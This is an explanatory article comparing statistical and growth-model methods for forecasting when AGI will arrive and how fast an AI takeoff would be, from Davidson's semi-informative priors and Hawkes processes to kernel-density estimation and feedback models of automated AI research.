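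1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson mostly uses v = 1, which in gamma-distribution terms means one imaginary success in roughly N years, and the chance of success then reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. Davidson judges values of v as low as 0.1 or as high as 10 unreasonable. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, 50 years of failure would cut the annual chance to 1/600 if v = 0.1, but only to 1/105 if v = 10.

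That leaves N, which Davidson estimated from four kinds of historical comparison:

- **Ambitious goals of scientific fields.** Eleven examples of major advances took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the bias toward fields that succeeded, Davidson took 1/300 as a conservative figure and 1/50 as an optimistic one.
- **Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If ten of these would be transformative, and fewer than one in twenty arrives in a decade, the figure should be below 1/100.
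- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Assuming two in history, and adjusting for the faster pace of modern progress, the figure should be below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians had resolved these at a rate of about one in 170 per year.

Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The table shows how much the results depend on this number, using calendar years as trials and starting in 1956. The last column applies the same formula after 70 failed trials.

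| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson then repeated the exercise with inputs that were growing unusually fast. For researchers, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. Davidson estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research in general, so AI was getting through its trials faster than a typical field. (Counting every researcher-year as a separate trial would make the rate grow with the field. Davidson rejected this version partly because even a thousand years of failure would leave it just as confident about the following year.)

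Davidson had to decide how much weight to give a doubling of compute. One estimate came from image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years. This is about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years doubled about once in the same period, so one doubling of research counted as much as about five doublings of compute. Other estimates used biology. One gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations. Another sets the 50% point at all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The largest training runs have since used well over 10²⁴ operations.

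These were the resulting chances of AGI by 2036:

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The start date of 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Starting then raises the probabilities because it excludes most of the failures.

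For the headline estimate, Davidson gave 30% weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible, then updated the weights by how well each fitted the absence of AGI so far. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) puts the 10th percentile of this distribution at about 2044 and the median after 2100.

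### What the method leaves out

By design, the forecast excludes everything that AI systems can do. It also excludes how fast they are improving, how far they are from AGI, how much computation AGI might need on a detailed account of how to build it, and what AI researchers expect. (The biological estimates for compute are a partial exception, and Davidson admits that they depart from the spirit of the exercise.)

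In 2021 Davidson thought that ignoring evidence from AI itself made the near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were clearly far from AGI. By late 2026 the same omission makes them too low. Davidson had calculated in advance that if AGI did not arrive by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%. The method therefore counts the five years in which AI went from writing passable paragraphs to doing a day's software work only as five more years without AGI. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a single year rests on the kind of evidence this method ignores. The report is useful as a record of what a careful person could say without looking at AI, but it is no longer a good guide to when AGI will arrive.

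Davidson's argument that decades of failure are weak evidence against AGI arriving soon has held up better. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the first 64 failures lower the annual probability only to 1/364. Anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 was relying mainly on a belief that it had always been extremely hard, rather than on the failures.

Critics objected to the assumption that the chance of success is constant. In the discussion under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one commenter called the model worthless because it assumes the field is in the same position after every failed trial. The commenter argued that ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying, but that success was almost inevitable by the late 19th century. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant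 materials for the filament, each with a similar chance of working. The critic accepted this for Edison's search, but not for the whole effort to develop electric light, which had lasted nearly a century and was almost over by then.

The critic is right about the long run, but Davidson partly answers the objection. In an alternative model, AGI requires several steps in sequence, so the chance of success starts near zero, rises for decades and then slowly falls. After about 50 years, its annual probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This holds only if the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain. Davidson also considered a case with three independent parts, each unsolved since 1956 and each following Laplace's rule. The chance of finishing all three by 2036 was 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single part. Knowing how much work remains can therefore change the forecast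 far more than the choice of model does, but the method doesn't use that information.

The reader who defended Laplace's rule made a different complaint, that Davidson counts the same failures twice. People call AGI highly ambitious partly because nobody built it in 65 years. Davidson uses that judgment to choose a low first-trial probability, then lowers the probability again for the same 65 years. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labor, but conceded that hindsight may have made the range too conservative.

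Davidson's best argument against Laplace's rule is that greater optimism about AGI in 1956 can lead to less optimism today. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. By 2020, the failures would have raised the probability that AGI is impossible above 90%, leaving less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. With a lower first-trial probability of 1/100, the probability that AGI is impossible would rise only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%.

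### Breakthroughs that lead to others

In all the models so far, one breakthrough has no effect on the true rate of the next. The Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, drops this assumption. Its intensity is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ μ(t − Tᵢ)

where λ₀ is a background rate, the sum runs over all past events at times Tᵢ, and μ describes how much each event adds to the rate and how quickly the effect fades. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) illustrates this with λ₀ = 1/2 and μ(t) = exp(−2t). If the unit is a year, a single event after a long quiet period lifts the rate from 0.5 to 1.5 a year, and half of the increase is gone in about four months. The chance of an event in the coming year is 39% during a long quiet spell and 61% just after a breakthrough.

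Each event in this example directly triggers half an event on average, which is the area under μ. Those events can trigger others, so clusters average two events, and the long-run rate is one a year instead of 0.5. Over long periods, the standard deviation of the number of events is twice that of a Poisson process with the same average. Earlier breakthroughs don't help predict the first one in a cluster, but once it happens, more become likely.

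Acceleration depends on whether each event directly triggers more or fewer than one other event on average. At 0.9, clusters contain ten events on average and eventually die out. If each event adds 2.5 × exp(−2t) to the yearly rate t years after it occurs, it triggers 1.25 others on average, and the expected rate eventually grows by about 65% a year without limit. A forecaster would need a long record to tell 0.9, which produces occasional busy periods, from 1.1, which produces runaway growth.

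*Hawkes Models And Their Applications* includes a Hawkes model in which each event temporarily lowers the rate of later events, as might happen if a breakthrough uses up the easiest ideas or if researchers spend the following year exploiting it. *Renewal Hawkes Processes* (2025) mentions another extension in which outside shocks also raise the background rate. In AI, a new generation of chips could be such a shock.

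Researchers have used Hawkes processes to model earthquakes, loan defaults and rapid financial trading. The closest published application to AI breakthroughs may be *Community Detection and Growth Potential Prediction from Patent Citation Networks* (2019), which used one to predict the growth of groups of related patents. Patents are numerous and have official dates. A similar model of AI breakthroughs would first need an agreed list of breakthroughs, and their dates would be uncertain because laboratories often announce results long after obtaining them. According to the patent study, the method also cannot handle events with the same arrival time, which would be a problem for AI because rival companies sometimes publish on the same day.

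Even with a good list, a cluster of breakthroughs has several possible explanations. Suppose a field has one breakthrough in ten years and then five in a single year. A forecaster who believes the rate is constant but unknown would raise the estimate from about 0.2 a year to 0.6 and keep it there until more evidence arrived. One who thinks compute drives the rate would check whether compute surged that year and expect breakthroughs to continue only if it kept growing. With the numbers from the Hawkes example, the burst would mostly fade within about a year. A pause in compute growth or evidence about whether the later breakthroughs used the earlier ones would help distinguish these explanations.

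## What does kernel-density estimation assume about progress?

Diffusions and point processes start from a rule for how progress happens. Kernel-density estimation (KDE) starts from a list of numbers, such as several experts' dates for a milestone. It places a small bump of probability on each number and adds the bumps together:

f̂(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − Xᵢ) / h)

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the observations, and f̂(x) is the estimated density, or probability per unit of x. The kernel, K, is the shape of the bump, usually a Gaussian (the standard bell curve). The bandwidth, h, is the bump's width, which for a Gaussian is its standard deviation.

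### A curve from five dates

Suppose that at the start of 2027 five forecasters expect a milestone at the start of 2028, 2030, 2031, 2035 and 2046, and that the bandwidth is two years. Each bump holds a fifth of the probability. Its height is 4.0% a year at the center, 3.5% one year away, 2.4% two years away and 0.2% five years away.

The height of the full curve at 2030 is the sum of the bumps' heights there. The 2030 forecast adds 4.0%, the 2031 forecast 3.5%, the 2028 forecast 2.4% and the 2035 forecast 0.2%, for a total of 10.1% a year. The curve falls to 0.2% a year at 2040, where the nearest forecast is five years away, and rises again to 4.0% at 2046.

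To get the chance of arrival by a date, a forecaster averages the share of each bump that lies before it:

P(T ≤ t) = (1/n) × Σ Φ((t − Xᵢ) / h)

The table gives the results for two bandwidths. All dates refer to the start of the year.

| | Raw dates | Bandwidth of 2 years | Bandwidth of 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival before 2027 | 0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| Arrival by 2032 | 60% | 51.5% | 45.6% |
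| Arrival by 2040 | 80% | 79.9% | 77.1% |
| Arrival after 2050 | 0% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

The wider bandwidth comes from a common rule, h = 1.06 × s × n^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the data and n is the number of data points. Another common rule, which also uses the spread of the middle half of the data to limit the effect of outliers, gives 2.4 years. The two results differ mostly because of the 2046 forecast. Without it, the first rule would also give 2.4 years. The choice of bandwidth matters most where data are sparse. At 2040, the density is 0.2% a year with the narrow bandwidth and 2.6% with the wide one. The wide bandwidth also erases the second peak.

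Botev, Grotowski and Kroese (2010), in *Kernel density estimation via diffusion*, object to bandwidth rules that assume the data are roughly bell-shaped, because people use kernel-density estimation to avoid assuming a shape. They propose a way to choose the bandwidth without that assumption. But no rule works well with only five observations, so a forecaster with so few should show the results for several bandwidths.

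The first row of the table shows a more obvious error. The milestone had not arrived by 2027, but the bumps put some probability on earlier dates. As Botev and colleagues explain, most kernels don't account for limits on the possible values, and at such a limit a Gaussian KDE gives about half the true density. This especially affects next year's probability. For example, the single-jump forecast starts with a density of 10% a year, but a Gaussian KDE of dates simulated from it would show about 5%. One remedy is to reflect the part of each bump that falls before today back into the future. Another is to smooth the logarithm of the remaining time, which can't produce a date in the past.

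### Survey answers and simulated dates

Survey analysts often use a close relative of KDE. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a forecasting survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, typically collects the three values that each respondent thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's values and take a weighted average of the curves. Each respondent therefore contributes a bump whose width depends on their own uncertainty. In a KDE of single dates, the bandwidth is used in place of that uncertainty, although no forecaster supplied it.

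According to the panel's report, the pooled curve may be less reliable below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, where it extrapolates. Half of each respondent's probability lies in those two regions, where the shape of the distribution depends on the type of curve the analysts chose.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how much such choices matter. It reanalyses the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced the 2047 estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution to three points from each respondent. This distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it often misses one of the points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski switched to flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled forecast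 hardly changed.

The method of pooling mattered more. Averaging everyone's probabilities for a given year lets a confident minority raise the early figures, while taking the median respondent's probability gives a more concentrated forecast. Adamczewski used the median, though with very low confidence that this was an improvement, and merged the question about automating all tasks with one about automating all occupations. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, compared with 2031, 2047 and 2110 in the earlier analysis of the tasks question. Part of the difference arises because respondents gave much later dates for occupations.

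Analysts rarely apply a plain KDE to the raw survey answers because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. When the survey asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. A bandwidth based on the standard deviation would be hundreds of thousands of years wide.

KDE proper appears in simulation software. Squiggle, a programming language for probabilistic estimates, stores a simulated quantity as a list of samples. To compute a density, it smooths the samples with a kernel, whose width it chooses automatically by default. To compute the chance of falling below a value, it counts samples, so the smoothing changes the curve without affecting the probability of arrival by a given date. *Kernel Density Smoothing*, a manual page for the commercial modeling program Analytica, describes a similar default that users can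 adjust for more or less detail.

AI forecasters could apply kernel-density estimation to many of the simulations they produce. The website of the AI Futures Project, a small research group, plots its members' probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering, and can import a file of simulated dates as another curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency also rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035. A forecaster would have to smooth the logarithm of that increase, because on an ordinary scale, any bandwidth wide enough for the results in the millions would blur a thousandfold rise and a hundred-thousandfold rise together.

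### Smoothing a forecast is not modeling progress

The forecast's assumptions about progress are in the model that produced the arrival dates, so a smooth curve of those dates doesn't mean that the forecast assumes smooth progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) simulated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One of their models extends the trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025, the best public model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.

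Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years. With 2,000 working hours in a year, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. The central estimate for the doubling time was 4.5 months, which would make the wait 6.1 years. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last, the wait would be 3.1 years, and if each took 10% more, 14 years. Lifland gave these three patterns probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The required time horizon was even less certain, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, or from about 9 doublings to 23. (The full model also adjusts for cost, speed, AI's help with research and the delay before companies release their models.)

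These inputs account for nearly all of the spread in the simulated dates. With 10,000 simulated dates, smoothing with the outlier-resistant bandwidth rule would widen the standard deviation by about 1% at most. Revisions to the models have much larger effects. In May 2025, Lifland changed the time-horizon model in response to feedback, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a coding error in the other model's formula for how much AI speeds up research along the way. The error had shifted that model's median by about nine months.

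Running more simulations makes the curve less noisy, but it adds no evidence about AI. If the model assumes the wrong doubling time, the forecast will still be wrong after ten thousand runs.

### Three assumptions about the sample

KDE's assumptions matter more when the observations are real-world data, such as past yearly gains in capability, and the forecaster uses the curve to predict the next observation.

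First, kernel-density estimation assumes that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose a measure's yearly gains rose in equal steps from 0.5 to 1.5 units over ten years. Most people would expect a gain of about 1.6 next. A kernel-density estimate with a bandwidth of 0.3 gives the same curve as it would if those gains had come in random order. The curve is centered on 1 and leaves only a 13% chance of a gain above 1.5.

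The standard theory of kernel-density estimation assumes that the observations are independent. Forecasts aren't independent if the forecasters read the same essays and use the same trend lines, so twenty similar dates may contain little more information than one.

KDE also assumes that future gains will come from the same distribution as past gains. If companies doubled their spending next year or ran out of chips, that distribution would change, but the formula has no input for spending or chips.

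Finally, kernel-density estimation assumes that unobserved values lie near observed ones. This is reasonable between observations, where a gain of 1.05 is about as plausible as the gains on either side of it. Far above the largest observation, the estimate depends entirely on this assumption.

### How likely is a gain of five?

For the same ten gains, a KDE with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.3 assigns a probability of about one in 10³² to a gain of 5 or more, because 5 is more than 11 bandwidths above the largest observation. If progress averages one unit a year, a gain of 5 would be roughly the size of the 2007 jump in computer chess.

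If gains above 1 instead follow a power law with exponent 2, the share of them exceeding x is 1/x², so 1/25, or 4%, exceed 5. If half of all years have a gain above 1, then a gain above 5 has a 2% chance each year and an 18% chance of happening at least once in a decade.

The ten observations are some evidence against this power law. Five of them are above 1, and under the power law there is only a 5% chance that all five would stay below 1.5. But this evidence is too weak to justify a probability of one in 10³². Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that the power law is right and a 90% chance that gains never exceed 1.5. After ten years of these data, the chance that the power law is right falls to 0.6%, and the chance of a gain above 5 next year is about one in 8,500, which is still about 10²⁸ times the KDE's figure.

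The KDE's tail comes from the kernel, so the probabilities it gives to extreme changes are not findings about AI. A Cauchy distribution looks much like a bell curve near its center but has far heavier tails. With the same data and the same width of 0.3, a Cauchy kernel gives a 2.4% chance of a gain above 5. It also gives a 2.4% chance that capability falls by more than 3 units, even though a measure of the best AI so far cannot fall.

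### Extreme-value methods

Statisticians who need to estimate rare floods or financial losses use extreme-value theory, which models the tail separately from the rest of the data. In one common version, the analyst picks a high threshold, u, and keeps only the observations above it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

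P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, measures the typical size of the excesses, and the shape, ξ, measures how slowly the tail fades. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), and when ξ is negative, there is a largest possible value. The next table uses a threshold of 1 and a scale of 0.5.

| Shape, ξ | Tail | Chance that a gain above 1 exceeds 5 |
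|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Stops at a gain of 3 | 0% |
| 0 | Exponential | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | Power law with exponent 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | Power law with exponent 2 | 4% |

The forecast depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate. With k observations above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. For the five gains above 1, that is about 0.67 if the true shape is 0.5, which is too large to distinguish between the rows of the table. Telling a shape of 0.5 from zero takes about 35 observations above the threshold, or about 350 gains in total if only one in ten exceeds it.

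No measure of AI progress has 350 years of history. Monthly gains would supply more observations, but those gains would not be independent, because a single new model can affect many measures at once. An analyst could also pool gains from many technologies, but this assumes that jumps in AI follow the same distribution as jumps in ships and chess engines. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about that assumption. The fitted tail also describes only the mechanisms that produced the sample, so if AI began to improve itself in a new way, the old data would not show how large the gains could be.

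Extreme-value theory is still better than a Gaussian KDE for this purpose because it shows the uncertainty. An analyst with five large gains would report a range of probabilities that includes zero and several percent.

### Is KDE a gradualist's tool?

In the comment that expressed the takeoff debate in equations, davidad suggested that gradualists are more likely to use KDE than point-process regression. There is no mathematical reason for this preference. A forecaster could get a catastrophist's forecast from KDE by simulating 10,000 arrival dates from the single-jump model and smoothing them.

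Kernel smoothing is also a standard way to estimate the event rate of a point process. The analyst places a bump on the date of each event and adds them up, without dividing by the number of events:

λ̂(t) = (1/h) × Σ K((t − Tᵢ) / h)

Suppose a record shows breakthroughs in years 2, 5, 9, 10 and 11. With a bandwidth of one year, the estimated rate is 0.11 a year in year 7 and 0.88 in year 10, which looks like a burst. With a bandwidth of three years, the estimates are 0.38 and 0.42, and the burst almost disappears. At the edge of the record, the estimate is about half the true rate, so a constant rate would seem to fall near the present. The estimate also fades to zero a few bandwidths after the last event, so a forecaster needs a further assumption, such as a constant rate from now on, to forecast future breakthroughs.

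KDE has one real mathematical link to diffusion. Botev and colleagues point out that a Gaussian KDE solves the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads. If a particle starts at a randomly chosen observation and follows Brownian motion for a "time" of h², the KDE is the probability distribution of where it ends up. But this "time" is only the amount of smoothing, not calendar time. The particle moves along whatever scale the data use, and the data could have come from a process with enormous jumps.

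Published forecasts don't clearly show the habit either. Davidson, whose model of takeoff has no jump, used something close to a point process for the arrival of AGI. Lifland and Jurkovic extended growth curves and used neither tool as their model of progress. Two examples can't establish what most forecasters do, but they show that a forecaster's choice of tool is poor evidence of their view.

Associating kernel-density estimation (KDE) with gradualism is most reasonable when a forecaster fits a Gaussian KDE to past yearly gains and uses it to predict the next one. The Gaussian kernel has thin tails, so the forecast gives a large jump almost no probability, as a gradualist would. But a catastrophist could fit the same gains with a heavy-tailed kernel, or use KDE to estimate the sizes of the jumps in a jump process.

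## How do models of AI speeding up its own research produce a fast takeoff?

The most detailed forecasts of takeoff rely on growth models with feedback, in which the level of technology reached so far affects the speed of further progress. These models can represent AI that helps to build better AI, which kernel-density estimation can't do because it ignores the order of past gains.

### Fast growth without a jump

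The simplest version is

dA/dt = g × A^(1+b)

Here A is the level of AI technology, with today's level equal to 1, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. The growth rate is g × A^b, so g is today's growth rate and b measures how strongly the growth rate responds to A. If b is zero, A grows exponentially. If b is negative, the growth rate falls as A rises. If b is positive, the growth rate increases as A rises, which is called hyperbolic growth.

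For a positive b, the solution is A(t) = (1 − gbt)^(−1/b), which becomes infinite after 1/(gb) years. With g = 0.5 a year, that is 4 years if b = 0.5 and 8 years if b = 0.25. With b = 0.5, the first doubling takes 1.17 years, the second 0.83 and the third 0.59. Each takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

| Years needed (g = 0.5) | b = −0.25 | b = 0 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 |
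|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reach 10 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| To reach 100 | 17.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| To reach 10,000 | 72 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| From 100 to 10,000 | 55 | 9.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose human-level AI corresponds to 100 and superintelligence to 10,000. Takeoff then lasts about four months if b is 0.5 and 55 years if b is −0.25, although none of the four curves has a jump.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe growth up to some limit. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) models this growth in detail, including how far today's software might be from its effective limits.

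### What determines b

The usual starting point is a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find as the field advances. If R stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises, so progress with human researchers depends on hiring more of them.

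Once AI can do all of the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R becomes proportional to A. Substituting A for R gives an exponent of 1 + λ − β, so b is λ − β.

Economists usually express the same condition through the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. If λ is 1, then b = 1 − 1/r, and the two positive values of b in the table correspond to r = 1.33 and r = 2.

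Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the condition to cases where AI does only part of the research. They use elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Better algorithms affect the rate of new improvements directly, and indirectly by making AI more capable of research. The total elasticity is the direct elasticity plus the product of the elasticities along the indirect route. Acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1.

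For example, suppose the direct elasticity is 0.3, each 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 1%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.5%. The total is 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8, so growth fades. If each 1% gain in capability instead raised the rate of improvement by 0.8%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improve. The elasticities can also change, so acceleration may end well before any physical limit.

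### Why the dates spread out

Most models of AI feedback produce a range of dates because the forecaster doesn't know the constants, unlike a diffusion, where chance pushes each path up or down. The forecaster draws a value for each constant from a plausible range, follows the resulting smooth curve to the milestone, and repeats this thousands of times.

For a milestone of A = 100 with g fixed at 0.5, raising b from −0.25 to 0.5 shortens the wait from 17.3 years to 3.6. With b fixed at zero, raising g from 0.35 to 0.7 shortens it from 13.2 years to 6.6. If the forecaster instead knows both constants (b = 0 and g = 0.5) but random shocks move A up or down by about 10% a year, the hitting-time formula for Brownian motion with drift gives an average wait of 9.2 years, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 years.

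Evidence should reduce uncertainty about the constants, but hyperbolic growth leaves little time to gather it. After one year, A is 1.65 if b is zero and 1.78 if b is 0.5, and the shocks alone could produce a larger gap. After two years, the figures are 2.7 and 4.0, and a forecaster could probably tell the curves apart, but half of the four years have already passed.

### Roodman's model of world output

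The oldest use of this equation was to model world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and the rate has since halved.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to gross world product and added diffusion:

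dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is world output. The first term is the feedback, with B corresponding to b. The second term represents steady depreciation or appreciation, and dW is a tiny step of Brownian motion. Roodman chose the form of the noise partly because it makes the equation solvable. If X = Y^(−B), then infinite output corresponds to X = 0, and the date of the explosion is the hitting time when X, a fairly ordinary diffusion, first reaches zero.

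The data run from 10,000 BCE, when Roodman puts world output at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. The best fit has B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047 and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that output never explodes.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, shows how much chance matters over long periods. Of twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE with the same constants, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. In projections from 2019, imprecision in the constants alone gives the median explosion date a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 16 years. These ranges don't account for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

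There are signs that Roodman's model does not fully fit the data. When Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date and simulated forward, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations. The four most recent observations, all since 1990, were low relative to the simulations. A smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55 and an explosion in 2047 also implies that the world economy should be growing by about 9% a year today, three times the actual rate.

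A likely reason is that the feedback used to depend on population growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Over the last century, richer societies have had fewer children, so growth in output no longer produces as many new inventors. AI could restore the feedback, since a company with more money or better software can run more copies of an AI researcher. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of a great rise in output, but doesn't rule out a collapse. The 2047 date comes from extrapolating economic history and isn't based on evidence about AI.

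### Davidson's path from 20% to 100%

Davidson's three-year takeoff, from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, comes from a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Unlike Roodman, Davidson modeled AI directly. His basic method was to divide a distance by a speed.

Davidson measures the distance between 20% automation and full automation in effective compute, which is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys and by the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, with anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

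The evidence for this gap was weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only about 100.

Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half a power of ten a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. A more careful simulation that also excluded AI assistance gave 12 years.

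Davidson then added the feedback. If AI performs half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Output can rise further if AI does far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people eventually limit the total. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and, on Davidson's assumptions, by at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half gives a factor between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters gives one between 4 and 64.

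This feedback cut the best-guess takeoff from 12 years to 5. The median across simulations with varied constants was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. The median was lower than the best guess partly because the gap could not be large in runs where AGI needed little effective compute. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

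*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* models capabilities as rising continuously with training compute and better algorithms. Davidson then used judgment to adjust the results for some kinds of jump that the model excludes, and for delays in training and deploying AI. The median stayed at about three years, but the 10th percentile fell to 0.3 years and the 90th rose to 20.

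The model's dates are outdated. Its median date for AGI was 2043, partly because Davidson assumed that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubled every 2.5 years. A February 2026 model by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, starts from fivefold growth a year, or a doubling about every five months. Davidson's estimate of takeoff length is less sensitive to such errors because it doesn't depend on when the 20% mark is reached, but faster algorithmic progress would shorten it too.

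### The AI Futures Model's three stages

The AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025 that divides the automation of AI research into three stages, because AI's ability to write code and its ability to choose which experiments to run may improve at different speeds.

The first stage ends when AI becomes an Automated Coder (AC), meaning that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast, the model extends the trend in AI's time horizon to the level assumed necessary for an AC, but it includes more detail on how AI helps with research.

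The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third stage runs from SAR to superintelligence.

The same equations apply throughout:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

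dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is the efficiency of AI software. Experiment throughput depends on coding labor and computation, and adding labor without adding computation helps less and less. In the last stage, coding labor is so plentiful that adding more barely helps, and improvement comes mainly from taste. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, then with fixed chips the exponent b is m − β. Progress feeds on itself if m is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

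With parameters from Eli Lifland, one of the developers, the median case slowed after full automation, with each doubling of research speed from better taste alone taking 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In the group's earlier model, from April 2025, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If A in the simple equation is research speed, the earlier figure corresponds to a b of about 0.5, close to the table's last column, and the later one to about −0.26, close to the first. The same forecasters' estimate moved across nearly the whole table in eight months, mainly because they found a different way to estimate how quickly AI's taste improves.

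Takeoff was still fairly fast in many simulations, because companies kept adding chips. Superintelligence followed the AC within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. Lifland's estimates were 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production. The median date for the AC was late 2030 in the model and mid-2032 in Lifland's judgment. The project has since updated these dates.

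METR's Thomas Kwa found the model too sensitive to one of its 33 parameters. Depending on how much easier or harder successive doublings of the time horizon become, the AC could arrive in 2028 or 2049. Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

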